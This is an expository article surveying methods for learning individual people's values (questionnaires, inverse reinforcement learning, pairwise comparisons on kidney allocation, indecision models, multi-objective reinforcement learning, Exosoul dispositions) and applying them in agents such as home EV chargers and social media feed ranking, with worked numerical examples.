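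Centring subtracts the same number from each of a person's values, so it preserves their order, but it can still change what a system does. Suppose the questionnaire also covered thrift, and someone averaged 5 for thrift, 4 for nature and 4.5 overall. In the charger example, night charging scored 1.0 on thrift and 0.2 on the environment, and noon charging 0.6 and 0.9. If the software uses the uncentred averages as weights, night gets 5.8 and noon gets 6.6, so the car charges at noon. The centred weights are +0.5 for thrift and −0.5 for nature, which give night 0.40 and noon −0.15, so the car charges at night. The negative weight makes clean power count against an option, even though this person described someone who cares for nature as "moderately like me".

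The questionnaire shows which values a person puts first, but setting the weights in a weighted sum also requires knowing how much of one value she would give up for another. *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), the manual for the questionnaire, specifies which statistical analyses should use centred scores and which should not. A designer who turns the scores into weights has to make a similar decision, and should check the resulting choices with the user.

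Some of the 19 scores are also more reliable than others. Schwartz and Cieciuch analysed answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups and calculated Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people answer the items for a value consistently. For 15 of the values, alpha exceeded their threshold of 0.60 in at least 41 groups. For humility, it did so in only four, so the humility score in a person's profile is not very reliable.

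They also found that the groups had fairly similar priorities. In the median group, the average centred score was 0.79 for caring about people close to oneself, −0.11 for nature and −1.40 for power over others. A guess based on what most people say would therefore get much of a typical profile right, and the driver's profile is useful where it differs from that guess.

The questionnaire deliberately leaves out context. That makes one profile usable in many systems, but people's priorities can shift with the situation. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, give the example of someone who usually puts freedom before safety but reverses the order in a pandemic. Questionnaires written for a narrower purpose, such as those of Exosoul, a research project on software that acts according to its user's ethics, can relate more closely to the decisions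 being automated.

### Watching what people do

Liscio and colleagues also warn that questionnaires often produce incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not reflect how people behave. One alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, starts from behaviour. The method treats a person's actions as reasonably good ways of getting what she wants, and searches for the preference weights under which that would be true.

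Suppose the driver has charged her car at night for two years. She may put a high weight on saving money. Or she may put a high weight on the environment, but mistakenly believe that night-time power is clean or never have opened the settings menu. To tell these explanations apart, the software would need to estimate how well informed and careful she is, using only the same charging record. Liscio and colleagues cite the criticism that it is infeasible to estimate someone's rationality and values at the same time.

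The great advantage of learning from behaviour is that the stakes are real. But many moral choices never come up in daily life. Hardly anyone has had to choose between kidney patients, for example. Researchers can instead ask people what they would choose in hypothetical cases.

### Two patients and one kidney

A pairwise comparison presents two options and asks which should be chosen. In the kidney studies, each option is a patient described by a few features, and the participant decides who gets the only available organ. The usual way to turn the answers into weights is the Bradley–Terry model, which Keswani, Cousins and colleagues write in this form:

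ln( P(choose A) / P(choose B) ) = sum over features of (weight × (A's value − B's value))

The left side is the log-odds of choosing A. It is zero when both choices are equally likely and positive when A is more likely. The weights in this example are invented:

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B | Difference | Weight | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependants | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
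| Life-years gained | 10 | 20 | −10 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| Years waiting | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

The total is −0.4, so the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + e^0.4), or about 0.40, and the model predicts that this person is more likely to choose B. If her weight on life-years were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the total would be +0.1 and the probability of choosing A would be about 0.52. The predicted choice switches from B to A when the weight falls below 0.06.

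The weights also give the exchange rate that the questionnaire lacked. At 0.5 per dependant and 0.1 per life-year, one dependant counts as much as five years of life. A researcher estimates the weights by fitting a logistic regression to a set of answers, which finds the values that make those answers most probable.

If all three weights doubled, the exchange rates would stay the same, but the probability of choosing A would fall from 0.40 to 0.31. Large weights therefore describe someone who answers consistently, whether or not she feels strongly about the features.

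The model uses only differences, so it treats a gain of 10 years instead of 5 the same as a gain of 30 instead of 25. It would need an extra feature to represent the preferences of someone who thinks the first few years matter most.

A comparison can also mix a person's values with her beliefs about how the world works. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue that asking which patient should come first confuses means with ends. A participant may choose the sicker patient because she wants fewer people to die waiting, but she may be wrong about whether that rule would save the most lives. They instead asked people to compare the overall results of a transplant system, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after surgery, and used an optimiser to find the rule that produced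 the results people wanted.

The driver's choice of charging time is also ambiguous. If she chooses midnight over noon, she may want to save money, or she may be wrong about when the grid's electricity is cleaner. Her answer to a question about how much she would pay to avoid a kilogram of carbon dioxide depends much less on what she knows about power stations.

Some moral views cannot be expressed in single comparisons. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) consider people whose priorities concern a rule as a whole. For example, someone might want kidneys to go to rural and urban patients in proportion to their numbers. If she is asked to choose between one rural and one urban patient, she cannot apply this principle without knowing who gets all the other kidneys. Flanigan and Si prove that the strongest priorities of this kind cannot be detected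 from answers to such comparisons, however many are asked.

### Choosing the next question

People soon tire of comparing patients. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) notes that comparing every pair among 15 options takes 105 judgments. Modelling features instead of whole options reduces the number of questions needed, because an answer about two patients also gives some information about every other pair. A researcher can reduce the number further by choosing each question based on the previous answers, which is known as active learning.

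Suppose the researcher already knows someone's weights are 0.5 on dependants and 0.2 on waiting time, and that her weight on life-years is between 0 and 0.12. If her answers were perfectly consistent, the question about patients A and B would cut that range in half, since choosing A would mean a weight below 0.06 and choosing B a weight above it. The next question should split the remaining half, and ten well-chosen questions would shrink the range by a factor of about 1,000. Random questions would often waste her time. For example, if one patient had more dependants, more years to gain and a longer wait than the other, the researcher would learn nothing new from her answer.

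When several weights are unknown, each answer rules out some combinations of weights. Zilberstein and colleagues begin with questions that rule out a large share of the combinations, then switch to a procedure that provably converges on the person's weights if she answers without error. Their participants could say that two outcomes were equally good, and needed about 40 questions on average. The researchers assume that preferences can be described by weights because they show that the alternative could require too much information. If preferences could take any form in which more of each good thing is never worse, the information needed to find the best outcome for just two people could grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

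A drawback of active learning is that the most informative questions tend to be the ones the person finds hardest. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) examined 22,451 judgments that 1,727 Americans made in the Moral Machine, the self-driving car experiment. People took longer over dilemmas where the model put the probability of each answer close to one half. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues found that people also changed their answers over time more often on difficult comparisons.

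Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, investigated when this matters by simulating people whose true preferences they knew. They compared random questions with two active methods:

- **Changing preferences.** Some simulated people changed their preferences partway through. With few features, the better active method recovered quickly and still beat random questions. With many features and a drastic change, both active methods did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse, because they had chosen their questions on the basis of outdated answers.
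- **The wrong kind of model.** Some simulated people followed a short series of yes-or-no rules, while the software assumed weights. When the mismatch was large, active and random questions performed about equally, since no choice of question could make the weights fit.
- **Noise.** The better active method kept its advantage when people wavered only over close calls. When the weights themselves varied from one answer to the next, it kept the advantage only if the variation was small.

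These were simulations, so they show what could go wrong but not how often it does. A cautious designer could mix in some random questions and check how well the model predicts the answers.

### Borrowing from other people's answers

Another way to save questions is to begin with what other people have said. Kim and colleagues used a hierarchical model, in which each person has her own weights but those weights come from a distribution shared by her group:

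a person's weights ~ Normal(the group's average weights, Σ)

Here Σ records how much members of the group differ on each weight and which weights tend to vary together. If people who value saving infants also tend to value saving pregnant women, then an answer about infants changes the estimates of both weights. Kim and colleagues also translated the Moral Machine's characters into more general features, so an answer about an old man provided evidence of how the respondent values old people and men.

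To see how the model borrows from the group, suppose it estimates only one weight, the weight on life-years. The group's average is 0.10, but one woman's few answers suggest 0.02. The model combines the two figures, giving more influence to the more precise one. If the variance of her estimate equals the variance of the weight within the group, the result is halfway, at 0.06. With four times as many answers of the same quality, her estimate would have a quarter of the variance, and the result would move to 0.036.

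In the kidney example, the choice switches at a weight of 0.06. If her true weight is 0.02, she would choose patient A with a probability of about 0.60, while the group would choose B with about the same probability. The halfway estimate of 0.06 makes the two choices equally likely. Borrowing from the group improves estimates on average, but it pulls unusual people's estimates towards everyone else's. These people stand to gain most from a personal model, and they may need to answer more questions than others do.

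Kim and colleagues tested their model on samples of 4 to 128 Moral Machine users. They fitted it to each person's first eight judgments and predicted the remaining five. Its accuracy improved as they added people, even with only eight judgments from each. A version that treated everyone separately did not improve, because it could not use one person's answers to learn about another. The comparison also showed gains from using general features and from giving each person individual weights. Eight answers can therefore be useful when there are many similar people to learn from, but predicting five more dilemmas in the same format is a limited test of whether a model has captured someone's values.

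### When people would rather not choose

These methods usually require an answer. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) examined what happens when people can decline to choose. In its first study, two groups considered the same 15 pairs of kidney patients, described by age, drinking and number of dependants. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient from each pair. The 62 in the other group could flip a coin instead, and did so in 275 of 930 answers (about 30%).

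Neither ignoring the coin flips nor counting each as half a vote for each patient recovered the forced choices from the optional ones. When people had to choose, the more popular patient in each pair received 83% of the votes. Ignoring the coin flips would put that share at 89%, and splitting them would put it at 77%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin flips would have gone to the more popular patient under a forced choice. Many of the people who flipped a coin apparently leaned toward one patient but preferred not to act on it.

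For one pair of patients, 35 of the 62 people who could flip a coin did so, while 54 of the 60 who did not have that option chose the same patient. The second result alone would have suggested that the question was easy.

McElfresh and colleagues also describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When forced to choose, participants overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. Forcing a choice here can badly distort the weights. If someone picks the lighter drinker nine times out of ten, the Bradley–Terry model gives one drink a weight of ln 9, or about 2.2. With the invented weight of 0.5 per dependant, one weekly drink would count for more than four dependants, and a system using these weights could deny a kidney to a parent because of one extra drink a week. The person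 may have used the drink only to break a tie, but the model gives a consistent tie-breaker the same weight as a strong conviction.

People decline to choose for different reasons, and McElfresh and colleagues modelled several of them. Each model assigns a utility to each patient and has a threshold for declining. In a second study, 132 people who could flip a coin instead of choosing and 132 who could not each answered 40 questions. The researchers dropped the 26 people in the first group who never used the coin, fitted every model to half of each remaining person's answers and tested it on the other half. The table converts their reported log-likelihoods into the typical probability that a model assigned to a person's actual answer.

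| Model | The person declines when... | Best fit, coin allowed (of 106) | Typical probability, coin allowed | Best fit, forced (of 132) | Typical probability, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | the patients are too close | 29 | 43% | 26 | 63% |
| Max-δ | the patients are too far apart | 11 | 41% | 31 | 63% |
| Min-U | both options are poor | 8 | 41% | 1 | 57% |
| Max-U | both options are good | 22 | 44% | 1 | 58% |
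| Dom | neither patient is better on every feature | 0 | 39% | 2 | 56% |
| Standard logit | (no special reason) | 5 | 41% | 4 | 58% |
| Neural network | (no special reason) | 30 | 32% | 61 | 61% |
| Random answers | (at random) | 1 | 33% | 6 | 50% |

No single explanation suited everyone. The assumption that people decline to choose only when two options are nearly equal fit best for 29 of the 106 participants, and the idea that both patients deserved the kidney fit best for 22. The neural network fit best for 30 but did worse than guessing for the typical person, probably because 20 answers were too few to train it. When the coin was available, even the best model gave the chosen answer a typical probability of only 44%, compared with 33% for guessing among three answers. The study therefore provides much stronger evidence that people differ in why they decline than evidence of any one person's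 reasons.

McElfresh and colleagues also conclude that indecision models describe forced choices better than the standard logit, because Min-δ and Max-δ reached 63%, compared with 58% for the logit. A simpler explanation may be the limit the researchers put on the weights, which could not exceed 1. Min-δ and Max-δ score each patient by how far she is ahead of the other, which doubles the effect of every weight and may have helped these models describe people who answered very consistently. Min-U and Max-U lack this doubling, and they did no better than the standard logit.

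The estimated weights were similar whichever model the researchers used. Participants generally favoured patients who were younger, drank less and had more dependants. So a designer may not need the right theory of indecision to learn roughly what someone values. The theory matters more for deciding what to do when she declines to choose. If two options seem equally good to her, the system can pick either. If she feels torn, it should probably ask her. And if she thinks that nobody should play God with other people's lives, a motive that McElfresh and colleagues take from moral psychology, a more precise estimate of her preference would not address her objection.

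In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of comparisons needed to learn their preferences accurately. The example with one unknown weight shows why. Choosing patient A shows only that the weight on life-years is below 0.06, while "I can't decide" suggests that it is close to 0.06. But this inference depends on why she can't decide. If she declined because both patients were so deserving, her answer would be little evidence of how close the weight is.

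### Asking for reasons

People who decline or make a surprising choice can often explain why. Liscio and colleagues propose combining people's choices with their justifications, and having software ask what led someone to a particular action instead of asking about her values in the abstract. In their example, a participant called Amber appears to have unusual values in an online debate about Covid rules. Her software agent asks her to justify one of her votes, shows her the values it has inferred and lets her correct them. She may find that the software inferred the wrong values, or that its list left out something she cares about.

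Knowing people's reasons does not necessarily improve predictions of their choices. Zilberstein and colleagues let participants explain their answers in writing and gave both the answers and the explanations to large language models. None of the methods they tried predicted people's choices more accurately than the simple weights. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a profile that users can read, at least when a few well-chosen outcomes cover what people care about.

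Explanations are more useful for finding what the questions omitted. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities in words first, including priorities about the whole rule, and then using those priorities to interpret their comparisons. Someone who chose patient A might say that young children need their parents. The weight of 0.5 per dependant would then be right for A's two children but wrong for a patient who looks after two elderly relatives, and no number of comparisons would have revealed this if the form listed only "dependants".

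## Building a person's values into an agent's decisions

A designer who has learned the driver's values still has to decide how the charger should use them. The examples so far have put weights in the objective, so a large gain on one value can make up for a loss on another. A value can also set a minimum, so that the charger rejects every option below it and chooses among the rest on other grounds. Or the charger can run without using her priorities until her values conflict, then ask her what to do and store the answer.

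These methods can lead to different choices for the same person on the same evening. Suppose the driver can also charge at dawn, when the grid has some wind power:

| | Thrift | Environment | Weighted score (0.3 thrift, 0.7 environment) | Environment at least 0.5? | Thrift at least 0.7 and environment at least 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.44 | No | No |
| Dawn | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.59 | Yes | No |
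| Noon | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.81 | Yes | No |

With weights, noon has the highest score. A minimum score of 0.5 on the environment rules out night, so the car charges at dawn, the cheaper of the two remaining times. For the last method, the driver says in advance that she will accept any time that scores at least 0.7 on thrift and 0.6 on the environment. No time does, so the charger asks her to choose. It is January and her heating bill has just arrived, so she chooses night, though in June she might have chosen noon.

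With weights, a high score on one value can make up for a low score on another. A time that scored 1.0 on thrift and 0.3 on the environment would get 0.51, just ahead of a time that scored 0.5 on both. A lower limit of 0.5 on the environment score would rule out the first time, however much money it saved. But with limits, a tiny difference can decide the outcome. If dawn scored 0.49 on the environment, the car would wait until noon. Limits can also rule out every option, so the designer needs a fallback. Asking the driver lets her take account of things the profile leaves out, such as the heating bill, but it takes up her time.

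### Rewards with one entry for each value

A charger usually makes a series of decisions, because it can stop and start all night. Researchers often model such a series as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (such as the hour and the battery level), a set of actions (charge or wait), the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and the system looks for the policy that brings the highest total reward.

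In a multi-objective decision process, the reward is a vector with one entry per value:

R(s, a) = (R_thrift(s, a), R_environment(s, a))

Here s is the state and a is the action. Adding these vectors over a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) gives a total for each value. The person's weights then combine those totals into a single score.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two routes. A trip through the city centre scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a slower trip by highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For someone who counts efficiency twice as much as sustainability, the city route scores 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the highway scores 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. The highway therefore suits her better, even though it is slower and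 she cares more about efficiency. They warn that such results depend on the units. If the unit of sustainability were twice as large, its scores would halve, and the same weights would favour the city route, with a score of −4.6 against −4.8 for the highway.

Combining the values into one reward from the start would hide conflicts between them. In *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis, Rémy Chaput points out that an action scoring 0.5 on each of two values has the same average as one scoring 1 and 0. A system that stores only the average cannot distinguish a compromise between the values from the sacrifice of one, so it cannot ask the user which she would prefer.

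If the system keeps the vector intact, it can discard options that nobody with these values would want. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. The undominated options form the Pareto front. Night, dawn and noon are all on the front because, in any pair of them, each is better on one of the two values.

Weighting the values cannot select every option on the Pareto front. Suppose three options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two values. If the weights sum to 1, one of the extreme options always has a weighted score of at least 0.5, so the compromise, at 0.4, never wins. Requiring at least 0.3 on each value would select it. A designer who uses weights has therefore excluded some compromises before asking the user about their preferences.

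### Learning what serves a value and how much it matters

The driver's choice of route depends on how much she cares about sustainability and on what she thinks makes a route sustainable. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn these separately. They assume that people roughly agree on what serves a value (the grounding) but differ in how much weight they give each value.

They learn the grounding one value at a time:

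1. Someone compares pairs of trajectories and rates how much better one serves the value, from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for a tie.
2. A neural network gives each action in each state a reward for that value, and the algorithm adds up the rewards over each trajectory.
3. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the two totals into a predicted rating.
4. The algorithm adjusts the network to bring its predictions closer to the actual ratings, then repeats the process with more pairs.

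The ratings record how much better one trajectory is than another because rankings alone may not contain enough information. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three options, ranked A, C, B on one value and B, C, A on the other. Someone prefers A to B and B to C overall. If A, B and C score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.3), weights of 0.6 and 0.4 explain these preferences. If C scores (0.3, 0.7) instead, the ranking on each value is the same but no weights work, because preferring A to B requires a larger weight on the first value and preferring B to C requires a larger weight on the second. A grounding can therefore match how people rank the options on each value and still leave no weights that explain someone's overall preferences.

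Once it has a grounding, the 2026 method learns a person's weights from her behaviour by inverse reinforcement learning:

1. The algorithm starts with a guess at her weights.
2. It works out how someone with those weights would behave.
3. It compares how often that behaviour includes each action in each state with how often hers does.
4. It changes the weights to reduce the difference and repeats.

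The researchers tested both parts on simulated people whose true weights they had set. In one simulation, firefighters in a burning high-rise balance professionalism against proximity. Professionalism means following good practice, and proximity means saving lives above all else. Evacuating people through an intense fire serves proximity but may be unprofessional, since it endangers the firefighter. The other simulation, Roadworld, has 714 road segments from Shanghai and drivers who care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

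The learned groundings gave the right preference for at least 98.7% of random pairs of trajectories in the firefighter simulation and for all pairs in Roadworld. The firefighters' learned weights were within about 0.002 of the true ones.

In Roadworld, the algorithm reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly but sometimes got their weights wrong. For one driver, whose actual weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, it estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fuel use and travel time tend to rise and fall together on these roads, so very different weights can lead to the same routes. A route planner could use the wrong weights without harm, but a home charger using them would give weight to sustainability when she gave it none. Correct predictions in one setting are therefore weak evidence that the weights are right for another.

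Real people would also provide much less data. The researchers used 10,000 rated pairs for each value in the firefighter simulation and 7,000 in Roadworld. They calculated the weights from each simulated person's complete policy, not from a sample of that person's trips.

The assumption of a shared grounding may also fail. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that fairness can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work. If two coworkers care equally about fairness but mean different things by it, the algorithm could wrongly infer that one of them cares less.

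### Grouping people with similar weights

The 2025 study used a Swiss survey in which 388 train travellers each chose between two routes nine times, giving 3,492 choices. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the time between trains). Nine choices are little data for estimating how much weight one person gives each factor, so the researchers looked for groups of people who could share a set of weights.

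Their algorithm alternates between two steps. It puts each traveller in the group whose weights best match her choices, then adjusts each group's weights and the shared grounding to fit the choices better. Getting the grounding right takes priority over fitting people's overall choices. Because this process can get stuck in a poor solution, the algorithm keeps several solutions and sometimes changes one at random by adding or removing a group or moving some travellers between groups.

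More groups almost always fit better, since with 388 groups everyone could have her own weights. The researchers therefore also measured how often the groups' weights led to different choices. They settled on three groups:

| Group | Travellers (average over ten runs) | Largest weight | Share of choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.92 on comfort | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 on time | 79.7% |
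| Cost | 38 | 0.89 on cost | 81.6% |

Separate weights for each group matched 84.5% of choices, compared with 80.7% for one set of weights for everybody. With nine choices per traveller, the difference is about one more correct choice for every three travellers. The algorithm was not given people's reasons for travelling, but business travellers made up 23% of the time group, compared with 9% of all travellers. The cost group also contained twice the usual share of shoppers, though that amounts to only about six people.

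The groups may reflect values less closely than their names suggest. The travellers never said what they valued. The researchers defined time and cost efficiency by travel time and price, and called a route more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway. In the 28% of cases where those two features conflicted, this definition did not constrain how the algorithm scored comfort. The researchers suspect this is why the single set of weights put 0.99 on comfort, and it could also have enlarged the comfort group. Wanting a quick or cheap journey is also usually a matter of convenience, so the study is better evidence that grouping works than that it finds people's ethical preferences.

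A further test suggests that weighted sums of these values were themselves a poor fit. A single neural network for everybody, which scored routes without being constrained by the three values, matched 96.4% of choices. These figures measure fit to the choices used to train the models, so the network might do worse on new ones. Still, most of the choices that the three groups failed to match need not reflect differences between people. However, a traveller could not learn from the network's scores which values the system had attributed to her.

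Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extended grouping to series of decisions, again with simulated people. Their algorithm, SVSL-P, works as follows:

1. It estimates the grounding, the groups and their weights from an initial set of comparisons.
2. It tries out actions in the simulation, using one group's weights at a time, and stores what happens.
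3. At regular intervals it shows pairs of the resulting trajectories to some of the users, who say which they prefer overall and which serves each value better.
4. It reassigns users to groups, updates the grounding and weights, and merges groups whose weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value.
5. It improves its policy using the updated rewards and returns to step 2. The policy takes weights as an input, so each group gets its own behaviour.

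The researchers ran the tests in a smaller firefighter simulation with 15 users and a car simulation with 28. The values in the car simulation were reaching the destination, pedestrian safety and comfort. On comparisons kept out of training, SVSL-P predicted 96.8% of users' overall preferences in the firefighter simulation and 90.8% in the car simulation. PbMORL, an existing algorithm that the researchers adapted to form groups, predicted 92.2% and 89.0%. SVSL-P usually found four groups in the firefighter simulation, where users had five different sets of weights, and between four and six groups in the car simulation, where users had 14.

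The earlier grouping algorithm, which asks no further questions while the system learns to act, predicted 91.5% of the firefighters' preferences, almost as many as PbMORL, but the policies trained on its rewards performed very poorly. In the worst case, their weighted reward fell short of the best possible by 46.7 on average, compared with 0.17 for SVSL-P's groups. The algorithm had not learned from the initial comparisons how to judge the situations its own policy would lead to. This experiment showed the danger that Cross and colleagues warned of with their railway example.

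The extra questions would be a serious burden for real users. With the published settings, the firefighter run requires judgments on about 88,000 pairs of trajectories per simulated user. At ten seconds a pair, judging them would take a person more than 240 hours. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that real applications will need fewer questions.

### Asking the user when values conflict

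Chaput's method requires far fewer questions because it learns the effects of actions before it involves the user. He tested it in a simulated electricity grid with 20 households, five offices and a school, where software agents make decisions such as how much power to draw. The four values in the simulation are environmental sustainability, affordability, inclusiveness and well-being.

Five agents first explore the possible actions. One weights the four values equally, and each of the others puts a weight of 0.9 on one value and splits the rest equally among the other three. The agents use these weights only to explore, not to make decisions for the user. In each state, an agent tries the action it has tried least, so that no action looks good because of one lucky result. Chaput then freezes the set of actions and begins the phase that involves the user.

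For each action, the agents estimate its interest for each value, meaning the long-run reward it can be expected to bring. Interests grow with training, so a figure of 6 means little to a user. Chaput divides it by the interest the action would have had if it had always earned the maximum reward. If that maximum is 7, the ratio is 0.86, which is good, but if it is 11, the ratio is only 0.55. The rest of the method depends on four definitions:

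- An ethical threshold is the lowest ratio the user will accept for each value, such as 0.8 for one and 0.75 for another.
- An action is acceptable if it reaches the threshold on every value.
- A situation is a dilemma if no action on the Pareto front is acceptable.
- A context is a range for each measurement that describes a situation, such as the hour or the user's comfort. It covers a situation if every measurement falls within its range.

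If any actions are acceptable, the agent takes the one with the highest total interest. In a dilemma, it checks whether the situation falls within a context the user has already defined and, if so, repeats the action she chose there. Otherwise it shows her the available actions and their effects on each value. She picks an action and sets the ranges within which the agent should repeat it.

Chaput arrived at these definitions after simpler ones failed. He first counted a situation as a dilemma whenever the front contained more than one action, but every situation met this test. Even an action that scores 0.9 on all four values does not dominate one that scores 0.900001 on the first and 0 on the rest. He also tried to group similar dilemmas automatically, but one attempt produced 1,826 groups in 10,000 steps, far too many to ask anyone about. Letting the user set the ranges solved this and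 allowed for sudden changes in her preferences. A drop in comfort from 50% to 49% might matter to her, while a minute's difference at two in the morning may not.

In the main experiment, the agent asked 42 questions in 10,000 steps, most of them in the first 50 steps. It also removed nearly identical actions, which left two to six to choose from instead of eight to 25. The thresholds were high enough to make every step a dilemma, and lower ones would probably have led to fewer questions.

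The only user was Chaput himself, who knew the system thoroughly. He says the interface would probably confuse ordinary users. The experiment also did not test whether he would have made the same choices as the agent in the 9,958 steps it decided without asking. A user could reduce the number of questions to one by setting the widest possible ranges, so a low number is good only if the reused answers are right. A better test would interrupt the agent at random and ask the user what she would do.

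Users can also set their thresholds badly, so that the agent asks too often if they are too high or makes choices the user would have wanted to make herself if they are too low. Chaput recommends erring on the high side, because extra questions are safer than unwanted actions. But he admits that nobody wants to get up at three in the morning to settle a dilemma, and suggests that the agent could act on a default and save the question for later.

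Chaput also describes three simulated users with fixed rules, but reports no results for them. One, the "flexible ecologist", chooses the greenest action that keeps her comfort above a threshold, or the most comfortable action if none does. No weights can represent this rule. If her threshold is 0.5, she will let her comfort fall from 0.9 to 0.5 for a tiny environmental gain, but not to 0.49 for a huge one. Chaput's agent would not learher rule either, because it stores the action she chose and not her reason. If the grid changed so that the stored action put her comfort below the threshold, the agent would still repeat it until she changed the context. He proposes that later versions could infer rules from a user's choices, which would also help when the available actions change.

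### Exosoul

The systems described so far each run one device or simulation. Exosoul's software is meant to sit between a person and the many digital services she uses. It might choose her carbon contribution on a booking website or offer her place in an electronic queue to someone in a wheelchair.

The project began by looking for broad types of user. In *Exosoul: Ethical Profiling in the Digital World* (2022), Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 317 young people. It measured their ethical positions, including idealism and relativism, personality traits such as honesty and narcissism, and how far they held a worldview called normativism. It also covered their digital behaviour, including privacy violations, copyright infringement and the precautions they took. The researchers grouped people with similar answers into profiles. They compared profiles drawn from the data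 alone with profiles guided by a theoretical model, and examined how well each set predicted digital behaviour.

These are real people's answers, but they are used to predict behaviour, which can differ from what a user wants the software to do. Someone who downloads pirated films may think it wrong and may not want an assistant to do it for her. The researchers intended the broad profiles as a starting point, to be refined with data from each user.

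Later researchers ask people about specific situations. A 2023 questionnaire, which Donati and colleagues adopt, has 13 everyday scenarios. In one, the gate to a private park is open, the trees are full of ripe fruit and nobody is around. The respondent says whether she would take some of the fruit. She then rates four possible reasons from 1 to 5: the consequences for others, the consequences for herself, social norms and her own experience.

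Donati and colleagues treat the answers as evidence of dispositions, or tendencies to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, and a kind person may still snap at someone on a stressful day. So that software can use this, the questionnaire's designer describes each scenario as a list of facts ("private property", "no one observing") and gives each action its own four ratings. In their example, taking the fruit is (1, 4, 1, 3) and leaving it is (5, 2, 5, 4).

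The software records a disposition only if the respondent's reasons are close enough to the designer's description of the action she chose:

similarity = sum of the smaller rating in each pair / sum of the larger rating in each pair

A respondent who takes the fruit and gives her reasons as (1, 5, 1, 5) has a similarity of (1 + 4 + 1 + 3)/(1 + 5 + 1 + 5) = 0.75. If the cut-off is 0.7, the software records that in this setting, with these two kinds of action available, she chooses the first kind. Because the record describes the action by its four ratings rather than as "taking fruit", the software can apply it in other settings, such as an electronic queue. It can look for a recorded setting that shares many facts with the new one, then choose the action whose ratings are closest to those of the action she chose before. Donati and colleagues leave the exact matching rule to whoever builds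 the system.

The consistency test could discard sensible answers. Suppose someone takes the fruit mainly because it would otherwise rot, and gives her reasons as (4, 2, 3, 5). Her similarity is 7/16, or about 0.44, so the software records nothing, even though she has not contradicted herself and just sees the action differently from the designer. The model treats the designer's ratings as objective for simplicity, much as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume a shared grounding, but Donati and colleagues say a real system could tailor the ratings to the individual.

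One advantage of dispositions over weights is that they can account for which options are available. Donati and colleagues describe a person who tends to choose an apple when offered an apple, a peach and a pear, but a peach when there is no pear. Fixed weights cannot explain this, because removing the pear does not change the scores of the apple and the peach. The disadvantage of dispositions is that each answer reveals less about other situations, so the software may need many more answers.

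The 2026 model is theoretical, with no data or user tests. Donati and colleagues plan to turn recorded dispositions into decisions using inductive logic programming, a technique that learns logical rules from examples. The 317 young people described themselves and their behaviour but did not judge any choices software had made for them.

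## Ranking social media feeds by each user's values

Social media feeds are a convenient place to test personal value models on real people because each user already gets her own order of posts, a browser extension can change that order without the platform's help, and she can judge the result. Platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, which is how likely a user is to click on a post, reply to it, share it or linger over it. Researchers have measured how good a proxy engagement is for what users want to see.

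### What engagement ranking promotes

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter (now X) from February 2023. For each of 806 US users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. Because users choose whom to follow, the difference between the two sets shows what the ranking adds to their own choices.

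| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking, so the proxy worked for the company. Users reported that the ranked feed was barely better than a chronological one and that its political tweets were worse. Both differences are small, and they do not show that people disliked the feed as a whole.

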